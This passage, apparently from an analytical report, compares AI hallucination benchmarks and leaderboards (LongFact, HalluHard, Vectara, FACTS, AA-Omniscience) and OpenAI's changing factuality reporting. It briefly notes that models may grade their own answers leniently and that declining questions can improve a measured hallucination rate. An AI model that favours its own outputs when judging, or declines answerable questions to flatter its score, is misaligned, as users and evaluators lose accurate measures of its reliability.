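| LongFact, objects | 0.8 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| FActScore biographies | 1.0 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 24.2 |

Search made a large difference for biographies and a much smaller one for LongFact. OpenAI writes that it follows the two original tests in reporting claim-level error rates, but these rates leave out LongFact's recall, so the results don't show whether the more accurate models also gave less information.

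Error rates on the public prompts did not reliably predict error rates on ChatGPT prompts. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, without search, made errors in only about 1% of its LongFact claims, compared with 12.9% of its claims on the ChatGPT prompts, where it could search. o3 had a much higher error rate than GPT-4o on LongFact but nearly the same rate on the ChatGPT prompts. Differences in grading may explain some of this, but the choice of prompts probably explains most of it. OpenAI has used other prompt sets for later models, so their rates aren't directly comparable with these either.

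### From claims to whole answers

With independent errors, answers with n claims and a claim-level error rate of e have a response-level rate of 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which climbs quickly as answers get longer:

| Claims in the answer | 1% of claims false | 4.5% of claims false |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | 28% |
| 35 | 30% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

An answer in OpenAI's ChatGPT test contains about seven claims, and a ChatGPT biography in the FActScore study contains about 35. OpenAI's grading instructions allow for up to 100 claims per answer. A model that gets 1% of claims wrong on LongFact could therefore make at least one mistake in most of its longest answers.

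By this formula, about 28% of gpt-5-thinking's answers to the ChatGPT prompts should contain an error, but OpenAI's response-level rate is only 4.8%. One reason is that the response-level rate excludes minor errors, which the claim-level rate includes. Errors also tend to cluster. If a model confuses two people with the same name, it may make ten false claims in one answer and none in the next nine. OpenAI's figures don't show how much each factor contributes, but the share of answers with any error, including minor ones, is probably well above 4.8%.

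### Mistakes by the grader

These calculations assume that the grader is always right. Suppose instead that it marks a share a of true claims as false and misses a share m of false claims. If the true error rate is e, the measured rate will be e(1 − m) + (1 − e)a.

The table below uses a false-alarm rate of 3% and a miss rate of 20%. The last two columns are for answers with 20 claims and assume that errors, including the grader's, are independent.

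| True claim-level rate | Measured claim-level rate | True response-level rate | Measured response-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.5% | 33% | 61% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 88% | 90% |

When errors are rare, nearly all the claims are true, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are real errors. At a 3% false-alarm rate, a perfect model would have a measured error rate of 3%. The better model in the table makes a fifth as many errors as the worse one, but its measured error rate is more than two-fifths of the worse model's. If OpenAI's grader made mistakes equally often on all models, the true proportional reduction in errors from o3 to gpt-5-thinking was at least as large as the published one.

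A grader may well be more lenient toward some models than others, though. In the tests on public prompts, o3 graded its own answers, and a model might be more likely to mark its own false claims as correct than another model's. Web searches should limit this problem. Such leniency would also have raised o3's score, so it can't explain why o3 did so badly.

To check the grader for the ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI had people independently assess claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. This is plausible, since subtle errors are easy to miss, but OpenAI doesn't report how many claims it checked or how often each side was right.

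The 75% agreement rate also seems inconsistent with the error rates. In ordinary answers, the grader marked at most 13% of claims as incorrect. If people disagreed with it on 25% of the claims in a typical sample, then at least 12% of the sample must have been claims that the grader accepted and people rejected. That doesn't fit well with OpenAI's conclusion that the grader catches more errors than people do. Perhaps the sample contained an unusually large share of claims that the grader had rejected, or people were also allowed to answer "unsure".

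Even a much higher agreement rate wouldn't be very informative on its own. If people reject 10% of claims, a grader that accepts everything will agree with them 90% of the time. Publishing the grader's false-alarm rate and miss rate separately for each model would be more useful, because readers could then correct the measured rates.

### HalluHard and cited sources

HalluHard is a much harder test of long answers. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about coding. After each answer, a language model playing the user asks a follow-up question, for three turns in total. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims, except in coding.

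The judge, a system built around GPT-5-mini, first extracts claims that come with a citation. It then searches for the cited source in up to five rounds and reads relevant passages from the full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support the claim. In one example, a claim cites the real SimpleQA paper but fails because it says the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, which SimpleQA's rules exclude.

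For coding, the judge assesses the whole answer and counts it as a hallucination if it contains, for instance, a nonexistent package or function. The published averages therefore combine three claim-level rates with one response-level rate. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used only 100 opening questions from each of the other three areas and sampled up to five claims from each answer. The five-claim limit stops long answers from dominating the results but doesn't penalize a model for leaving things out.

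The two models with the best average results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking, both date from late 2025:

| Hallucination rate, % | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
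| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. But with search, Opus did slightly worse on coding and GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on legal cases. Differences of a few points may be noise. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% at low reasoning effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, with no obvious reason for the rise at medium.

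Search was much better at preventing invented sources than at making models describe real ones correctly. On the research questions, the share of Opus's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, while the share not supported by the cited source's content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. They also found that GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources. This probably explains some of Claude's advantage, since an encyclopedia page is easier to read and summarize correctly than a paper.

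Without search, GPT-5-thinking had an average hallucination rate of 64.8% on HalluHard, compared with between 1% and 4% on LongFact and FActScore in OpenAI's tests. HalluHard has harder questions and a much stricter standard. A true statement counts as a hallucination if the cited source supports only part of it, and in the legal questions a wrong year in the citation is enough. The 64.8% is therefore not the share of GPT-5-thinking's statements that were false.

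Fan and colleagues compared their judge's labels with those of two people who had each read the relevant papers. Each person labeled the claims in ten answers, more than 120 claims in all. The table shows how often each pair agreed.

| Agreement, % of claims | Does the source exist as cited? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 93.5 | 92.5 |
| HalluHard's judge with the people | 97.0 | 87.9 |
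| An OpenAI model with web search, with the people | 98.0 | 84.9 |
| SAFE with the people | 94.0 | 81.8 |

HalluHard's judge seems somewhat better than SAFE at checking content, as expected of a system that reads full texts. It beats the OpenAI model by only about four claims, which could easily be chance, but it costs about a third as much to run. All the claims came from the research questions, so the comparison doesn't show how well the judge handles legal or medical sources.

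In the three areas with citations, hallucination rates rose over the course of a conversation. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. They found that about 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in first answers to research questions reappeared later. Most did not, so this probably explains only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, since they tend to ask for more specific details. In coding, the rate fell in later turns, apparently because the conversations narrowed from building a whole program to fixing a single function.

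## Independent leaderboards

An independent leaderboard gives models from many developers the same test, with the same instructions and grader. This is fairer than comparing different companies' system cards. But the testing costs money, the groups that pay for it have their own interests, and rankings depend heavily on the test. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on a factuality leaderboard that Google runs, but did not make the top 25 on one run by Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations.

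### Vectara's short articles

Vectara launched its leaderboard in November 2023. Each model is asked to summarize articles using only the information in them. A classifier called HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) then compares each summary with its article and scores it from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (fully supported). A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5, so it is a response-level rate for grounding. Refusals don't count, so a model could improve its rate by declining difficult articles. To expose this, Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarized.

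The first version had about 1,000 articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN and Wikipedia. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao et al., 2025), which Vectara staff co-wrote, reports that half of the articles had at most about 217 words and a quarter had at most 42. A 42-word article leaves little room for mistakes in a summary, and the leading models' hallucination rates soon clustered near zero. In early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 1.5% and its o1 had a rate of 2.4%. The difference is about nine summaries, which could easily be chance.

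At rates this low, wrongly flagging even 1% of good summaries would add more to a model's rate than the gap between these two. Tamber and colleagues tested an open version of HHEM on four sets of summaries that people had labeled. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of good summaries a detector accepts and the share of bad ones it catches, so random guessing gets 50%. HHEM averaged 66% when judging whole summaries, while the best method tested, a prompt for GPT-4o, averaged 77%. One of the four sets was especially hard for HHEM because the people who built the set had picked articles on which HHEM and other detectors disagreed. The commercial version that Vectara now uses may also be better.

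Tamber and colleagues got better results by showing a language model other summaries of the same article, along with the hallucinations people had found in them. On the hardest set, this raised balanced accuracy to 84%, compared with at most 69% for existing methods. However, the method requires people to label several summaries of every article first, and that set had only 75 articles.

Hugging Face (2024), a company whose website hosts AI models and leaderboards, used Vectara's board as the worked example in a guide to building leaderboards. In 2024 the site also hosted a separate Hallucinations Leaderboard, which ran open models through a collection of existing academic tests.

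### The harder replacement

In late 2025, Vectara replaced the articles with about 7,700 others, some as long as 32,000 tokens. They cover fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology, and Vectara considers about half of them complex. One is a passage from a technical manual about which pins on a chip determine how it starts up.

Rates rose sharply. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for complex articles and generally rose with length. Part of the effect of length probably comes from the instructions, which limit a summary to 20% of the article's length, or about 43 words for a 217-word article and 2,000 words for a 10,000-word one. Longer summaries contain more claims, and so more chances for error.

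Vectara sells HHEM and a hallucination corrector, and its announcement of these results ends by offering both to readers. High hallucination rates for famous models are good advertising for these products. This doesn't mean the results are wrong, and Vectara has released an open version of HHEM that outsiders can test. But the articles are private and the current classifier is a commercial product, so nobody else can fully reproduce the rankings.

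### Why reasoning models did worse

Many of the models with high hallucination rates on the new board are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Vectara had noticed a similar pattern on the old board when DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* compares R1 and o1 with ordinary models from the same developers. It uses both HHEM and pairs of language models as judges, the latter following a method from Google.

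| Summaries judged to contain a hallucination, % | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 (reasoning) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 14.3 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

All four methods rated R1 worse than V3, but the gap was much larger with HHEM. The language-model judges ranked OpenAI's models in the opposite order from HHEM. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning causes hallucinations, and suggested that HHEM may catch errors that the other judges miss. That is possible, but the comparison has no human labels to show which judge was right, and Tamber and colleagues later found GPT-4o more accurate on average than the open version of HHEM.

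Vectara says R1's rate is high because it wrote many more borderline summaries than V3. Another possibility is that reasoning models draw more inferences and add more background knowledge, which the instructions forbid even when it is true. Nobody seems to have tested this on Vectara's articles. Human reviewers could do so by sorting the flagged claims into those that are false and those that are true but missing from the article.

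### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (December 2024) introduced a grounding test with 1,719 examples, each consisting of a document, a request and an instruction to use only the document. About half of the documents are medical or legal. Some requests are for summaries, while others require the model to find facts, compare concepts or list pros and cons.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses three language models as graders: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They first check whether a response addresses the request, and the response fails if all three decide that it doesn't. This rule is meant to stop models from scoring well with vague answers. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model might reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", which is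 fully grounded but doesn't explain why revenue fell.

Each judge then accepts a response only if the document supports every claim in it that needs support. The final score is the share of responses each judge accepts, averaged across the judges, so it is a success rate rather than an error rate.

Google used judge models from three companies because models tend to rate their own answers higher. Jacovi and colleagues found that the judges rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average. Google's models took the first three places at launch, led by an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with 83.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4o also ranked the two Gemini Flash models first and second on both the public and the private examples, so the result wasn't due to Google's judge favoring Google's models.

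OpenAI's reasoning models came last, with o1-preview scoring 61.7% compared with 78.8% for GPT-4o. This supports Vectara's suspicion about reasoning models, but later results on the same examples were mixed. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored only 36.2%, while GPT-5, also a reasoning model, scored 69.6%, compared with 45.6% for the non-reasoning GPT-4.1. The early reasoning models' low scores therefore don't seem to be an unavoidable result of reasoning.

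### How strict are the judges?

The judges make many mistakes. Google compared them with human labels on 402 responses, and on another 320 when it chose new judges in 2025. For the two new judges, the figures in the last two columns are calculated from their published precision and recall.

| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded responses accepted | 56% | 45% | 32% | 51% | 32% |
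| Grounded responses rejected | 5% | 11% | 17% | 17% | 27% |

All five judges missed roughly a third or more of the ungrounded responses. The two new judges also rejected more of the grounded ones, which probably explains why the top score on the same examples fell to 74.2% in 2025 even though the models were newer.

If the new judges made errors at the same rates on every model's responses as on these 320, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score about 78%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% would be close to the highest possible score. The error rates must vary between models, however, because at the rates in the table even a model whose responses were all ungrounded would score about 42%, and o3 scored less than that. Some of o3's responses may also have failed for not addressing the request. Still, a score of 74.2% does not mean that a quarter of the responses contained a real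 error.

### The wider FACTS suite

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) added three more tests. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe all four parts:

- Grounding uses the same examples as before, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges.
- Parametric is a closed-book test of short questions that reflect what people search for, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The answers are all in Wikipedia.
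- Search asks questions that usually take several steps to answer, and gives every model the same search engine.
- Multimodal asks about images. A response has to include most of the essential facts on a list written by people, and it must not contradict anything on the list or in the image.

The overall FACTS Score is the average of the four accuracies. The table has six of the 15 models that Google tested.

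| Accuracy, % | Overall | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 69.9 | 41.0 | 30.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.9 | 58.3 | 41.5 | 16.0 | 67.9 |

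Multimodal scores are low partly because the standard is strict. One response described a mural correctly in every essential respect but failed because it said the artist's signature was white and inside the painting, when it was black and below it. The judge is also unreliable here, since people agreed with only 63% of the contradictions it reported.

Gemini 3 Pro's overall average was nearly seven points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its Grounding score was five points lower. Google DeepMind's announcement highlights the large gains on Search and Parametric in its text but shows the fall on Grounding only in the table.

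The gain on Search may also be somewhat inflated. Google removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and used earlier Gemini models to select some of the remaining questions for difficulty. As with SimpleQA and GPT-4, this puts the models used for filtering at a disadvantage, and probably closely related models too. Gemini 2.5 Flash came last on Search and Gemini 2.5 Pro third from last. But this is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 63.9% to 83.8%, since Gemini 3 Pro also outscored every other company's model.

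Parametric gives models no credit for declining to answer. GPT-5 mini declined 68% of the questions and answered about half of the rest correctly, so it was wrong on 16% of all questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined only 5% and was wrong on about 64% of all questions, but it ranked well above GPT-5 mini on this part because its accuracy was nearly twice as high. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones would give GPT-5 mini a score of about zero and Gemini 2.5 Flash about −34. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that guessing is the best strategy for accuracy and publish the share of questions each model declined, but they don't include that share in the headline score.

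The suite has 3,513 public examples and a slightly larger private set, and scores are averages over both. Kaggle holds the private examples and runs all the tests. However, VentureBeat describes Kaggle as Google's data science unit, and Google researchers designed the questions. Other developers therefore have to trust Google to keep the private examples away from the teams that train Gemini, though there is no evidence that it has failed to do so. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, as the leader on both Search and Parametric.

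### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis is a private company that doesn't develop large language models. Its outside investors include the AI researcher Andrew Ng. Its AA-Omniscience test, released in November 2025, rewards abstention much more than Google's leaderboard does. The original version has 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics in six areas: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

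Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write the questions from authoritative sources, then filter and revise them. One draft question, about which case had addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, could have many answers, so the revised version specified a Privy Council case from 2020. The system deleted other drafts, including one about when a page of Python documentation was last modified. It also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough.

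Using GPT-5 for all of this saved much human labor, but Jackson and colleagues warn that the wording may favor OpenAI's models. They chose a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the grader because its grades best matched people's. The grading instructions are not entirely consistent. An answer of 100.2 million is correct when the reference is 100 million, but 28.1 million is only partly correct when the reference is 28 million. Neither counts as a false answer, so the inconsistency affects accuracy more than the error count.

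Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero at launch: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. In the table, the wrong answers and the last three net scores are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Accuracy | Wrong answers, % of all questions | Wrong answers, % of non-correct replies | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
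| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 26% | about −6 |

Claude Opus 4.1 came first because it gave far fewer wrong answers than Grok 4 or GPT-5, although it also gave slightly fewer correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, gave fewer than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 but still had a better net score.

Jackson and colleagues announced in their launch post that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to give a correct answer. That result applies to these questions, which were chosen partly because models found them difficult. An easier set would have put many more models above zero. The ranking is more informative than whether a model scores above zero, though it varies by subject. Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business,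 and Grok 4 in health and science.

### Different winners for different measures

The leaders changed quickly, and at each of these four dates a different model led on each measure:

| | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate (share of non-correct replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 4.8 | Grok 4, 39% | Claude Haiku 4.5, 26% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
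| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| November 2026 (version 1.1) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

GPT-5.5 is the best-known example of the split. It had the highest accuracy in April, but 86% of its non-correct replies were wrong answers. It came third on net score on the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues maintained at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of at most 56% and a net score of 33, so it gave at most about 23 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with GPT-5.5's 37.

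MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate in September, at 1%. A model that small could hardly have answered many of the questions correctly, so it presumably achieved this rate by declining nearly all of them.

### A place in the headline index

AA-Omniscience has more influence than most factuality tests because it counts toward the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It was already part of version 4.0, which the company was using in April 2026. The current index gives a 10% weight to accuracy and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate, and does not include the net score.

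This formula is fairly generous to models that abstain. A model that declined every question would get 5 of the 15 available points, all from its hallucination rate of zero. A model with GPT-5.5's April results, which included answering 57% of the questions correctly, would get only 6.4 points, with 5.7 for accuracy and 0.7 for its hallucination rate.

The choice of formula also affects when guessing improves a model's expected score. When only accuracy counts, as on FACTS Parametric, any guess with a chance of being right helps. Under the net score, a guess helps if it is more than 50% likely to be right. In the index, the threshold is about 1 / (1 + 2w − h), where w is the share of questions the model doesn't answer correctly and h is its hallucination rate. With a hallucination rate of 10%, the threshold is 59% for a model with 60% accuracy and 67% for one with 70% accuracy, so the model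 that knows more has to be surer before a guess helps its score. This seems hard to justify, because a wrong answer does a user the same harm whichever model it comes from.

Artificial Analysis (2026) also upgraded the index's grader models in August and reported that this raised scores slightly. Small differences between index scores from before and after the upgrade may therefore be due entirely to the new graders.

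### Version 1.1

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions and warned that most models would score lower because the question set had changed, not because the models had become worse.

Claude Fable 5.1 didn't follow this pattern. Its net score was 43 on the old version in September and 46 on the new one, and its accuracy rose from 67% to 68%. If the company had only deleted 3,000 questions that Fable 5.1 could answer, the model's accuracy would have fallen to about 34%, so the new version must differ in other ways. The company may also have dropped many questions that Fable 5.1 got wrong, added new ones, or graded the answers differently.

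As of November 1, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led version 1.1 with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Carbon's hallucination rate on the board is 11%, and the 4.2% that Voss reported may be Gemini 4 Argon's rate. The board's figures imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. It gave fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1 but also far fewer wrong ones.

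Argon had the lowest hallucination rate but didn't reach the top three on the net score. Given its 4% rate, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

### Scores that belong to two models

Some scores listed for one Anthropic model include answers from another model. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard listed Claude Fable 5 with an accuracy of 65% and the label "Opus 4.8 Fallback". Claude Opus 4.8 had answered some of the queries meant for Fable 5, so the 65% reflects both models' answers.

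The effect on the overall score is probably small unless Opus 4.8 answered a large share of the questions. If it answered 10% of them and got half of those right, Fable 5's accuracy on the rest would be about 67% instead of 65%. The effect could be much larger within one area. For instance, if most of the rerouted questions were about health, the health score might reflect Opus 4.8's accuracy more than Fable 5's.

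The combined score is useful to customers whose own queries would be rerouted in the same way. A researcher studying whether newer models hallucinate less needs results for Fable 5's answers alone, along with the share of questions that went to Opus 4.8. On version 1.1, the entries for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are labeled "Default Fallback", which doesn't name the second model.

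## What OpenAI has reported, from GPT-4 to GPT-6

OpenAI has published factuality results since March 2023, but at almost every major release it has changed the test, the model it compares with, or the way it reports results, which makes its progress hard to track over the years. In the table, an absolute rate is a figure such as 33%, and a relative change is a comparison such as "30% fewer errors".

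| Release | Factuality test | Form of the results | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Internal adversarial questions, TruthfulQA | Relative and percentage-point gains, charts | GPT-3.5 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | SimpleQA, birthdays, open-ended questions | Absolute rates | GPT-4o |
| o1, December 2024 | SimpleQA, PersonQA | Absolute rates | GPT-4o |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | SimpleQA, PersonQA | Absolute rates | GPT-4o, o1 |
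| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | PersonQA | Absolute rates | o1 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | ChatGPT prompts, LongFact, FActScore, SimpleQA | Absolute rates for SimpleQA, relative changes and charts for the rest | GPT-4o, o3 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | ChatGPT prompts | Absolute rates | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | High-stakes and user-flagged prompts | Relative changes | Previous Instant model |
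| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | User-flagged prompts | Relative changes | GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Factuality-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes prompts | Chart, relative changes at launch | GPT-5.3 Instant |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | User-flagged prompts | Chart | GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | The same three sets as in May | Chart, relative changes | GPT-5.5 Instant |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | User-flagged prompts in the card, another internal test at launch | Chart in the card, absolute rates at launch | GPT-5.6 Sol |

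### From GPT-4 to o1

In the launch post for GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the model scored 40% higher than GPT-3.5 on an internal factuality test with questions designed to cause errors. The GPT-4 Technical Report gives the gain as 19 percentage points. If both figures describe the same test, GPT-3.5 scored about 48% and GPT-4 about 67%, because 19 is 40% of 47.5. Errors would then have fallen by about 36%, from 52% of answers to 33%. A chart showed results for nine subjects, including history, code and business, but OpenAI didn't publish the questions. OpenAI also said it had collected ChatGPT answers that users flagged as false and used them in training. Conversations of this kind became a test set three years later.

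OpenAI gave absolute rates for its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The model answered 44% of SimpleQA questions falsely, compared with 61% for GPT-4o, and gave the wrong date on 32% of questions about people's birthdays, compared with 45% for GPT-4o. On a third test, which checked longer texts such as biographies against Wikipedia, o1-preview averaged 0.78 false statements per answer and GPT-4o averaged 0.82. OpenAI also reported anecdotal feedback that the new models hallucinated more than the old ones, and said it needed to study areas its tests didn't cover, such as chemistry.

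### PersonQA and the rise from o1 to o3

By the time OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024, it had replaced the birthday and biography tests with PersonQA, its unpublished test about people. In April 2025, it reported PersonQA hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, up from 16% for o1. The first two columns below come from OpenAI's cards. The last two follow from the first two if both published figures are shares of all questions.

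| PersonQA, % | Correct | False | Abstained | False, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024 card) | 55 | 20 | 25 | 27 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025 card) | 78 | 19 | 3 | 20 |
| o1 (April 2025 card) | 47 | 16 | 37 | 25 |
| o3 (April 2025 card) | 59 | 33 | 8 | 36 |
| o4-mini (April 2025 card) | 36 | 48 | 16 | 57 |

OpenAI said it had expected o4-mini's result, since smaller models know less and tend to hallucinate more. It observed that o3 makes more claims overall, which leads to more accurate and more inaccurate ones, but said that more research was needed to find the cause of o3's result.

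The figures fit this explanation fairly well. For every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. It was also wrong on a larger share of its attempts, but a model that knew more than o1 could easily have a higher error rate if it also answered many questions that o1 would have sensibly declined. A user who checks every answer might prefer o3, while one who relies on the answers without checking would probably be better off with o1.

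The regression nearly disappears on SimpleQA. OpenAI reported that o1 answered 47% of those questions correctly and 44% falsely and, in the later GPT-5 card, that o3 answered 54% correctly and 46% falsely. As a share of attempts, false answers fell slightly, from 48% to 46%, so o3 doesn't seem to have become less accurate about facts in general. It abstained much less, and this raised its rate of false answers more on PersonQA, where o1 declined to answer over a third of the questions, than on SimpleQA, where o1 declined only about 9%.

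The comparison figures also changed between system cards. OpenAI reported a PersonQA hallucination rate for GPT-4o of 30% in the o1 card and 52% in the GPT-4.5 card two months later. GPT-4.5's rate of 19% is 63% lower than the 52% figure but only 37% lower than the 30% figure.

### Prompts from ChatGPT

OpenAI published PersonQA results for its gpt-oss models in August 2025 but left the test out of the GPT-5 card two days later. Its main test was now the set of ChatGPT prompts, which was more relevant because people use ChatGPT for much more than short questions about public figures.

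How much GPT-5 improved depends heavily on the test. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI's measured rate of false claims fell by 65% on the ChatGPT prompts and by 81% to 85% on the LongFact and FActScore prompts. On SimpleQA, though, false answers fell by only 13%.

| SimpleQA without web access, % of questions | Correct | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 |
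| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 52 | 4 |
| gpt-5-main | 46 | 47 | 7 |

The small model changed most. Compared with o4-mini, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 49 fewer false answers and two fewer correct ones per 100 questions. OpenAI accurately described this as an improvement in abstention. GPT-4o's accuracy had been 38% in 2024, so OpenAI had presumably updated the model since.

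In November 2025, OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.1 with tests of disallowed content built from cases that its existing models had not yet handled ideally. Hallucination rates for GPT-5.1 appeared in the GPT-5.2 card a month later. The news site Aigazine gives these figures for prompts designed to mirror ChatGPT conversations:

| | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
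| Incorrect claims, % of all claims | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Responses with a major error, % of all responses | 7.3 | 8.8 | 5.8 |

GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures. GPT-5.2's share of responses with a major error was 34% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 21% lower than GPT-5's. At launch, OpenAI compared GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1 and said that responses with errors were 30% less common.

These rates are on a different scale from those in the GPT-5 card. In August, gpt-5-thinking had an error in 4.5% of its claims and a major error in 4.8% of its responses. By December, the claim error rate had fallen by three quarters, while the rate of responses with a major error had risen by half. OpenAI may have updated the model, but both rates would normally move in the same direction if the model got better or worse.

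The two December rates are also hard to reconcile if answers were as short as in August, when they averaged about 7.5 claims. At that length, a 1.1% error rate would mean only about 8 incorrect claims per 100 answers. For both rates to hold, nearly all of those would have to be major errors in separate answers. Longer answers, or a grader that counted fewer minor errors, would explain the figures better.

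In March 2026, OpenAI switched to reporting results on narrower sets of prompts. It said that GPT-5.3 Instant, which answers quickly with little or no reasoning, hallucinated less than the previous Instant model. With web search, the hallucination rate was 26.8% lower on high-stakes topics and 22.5% lower on conversations that users had flagged for errors. Without search, the reductions were 19.7% and 9.6%. Two days later, OpenAI said that on user-flagged prompts, GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its responses were 18% less likely to contain any error.

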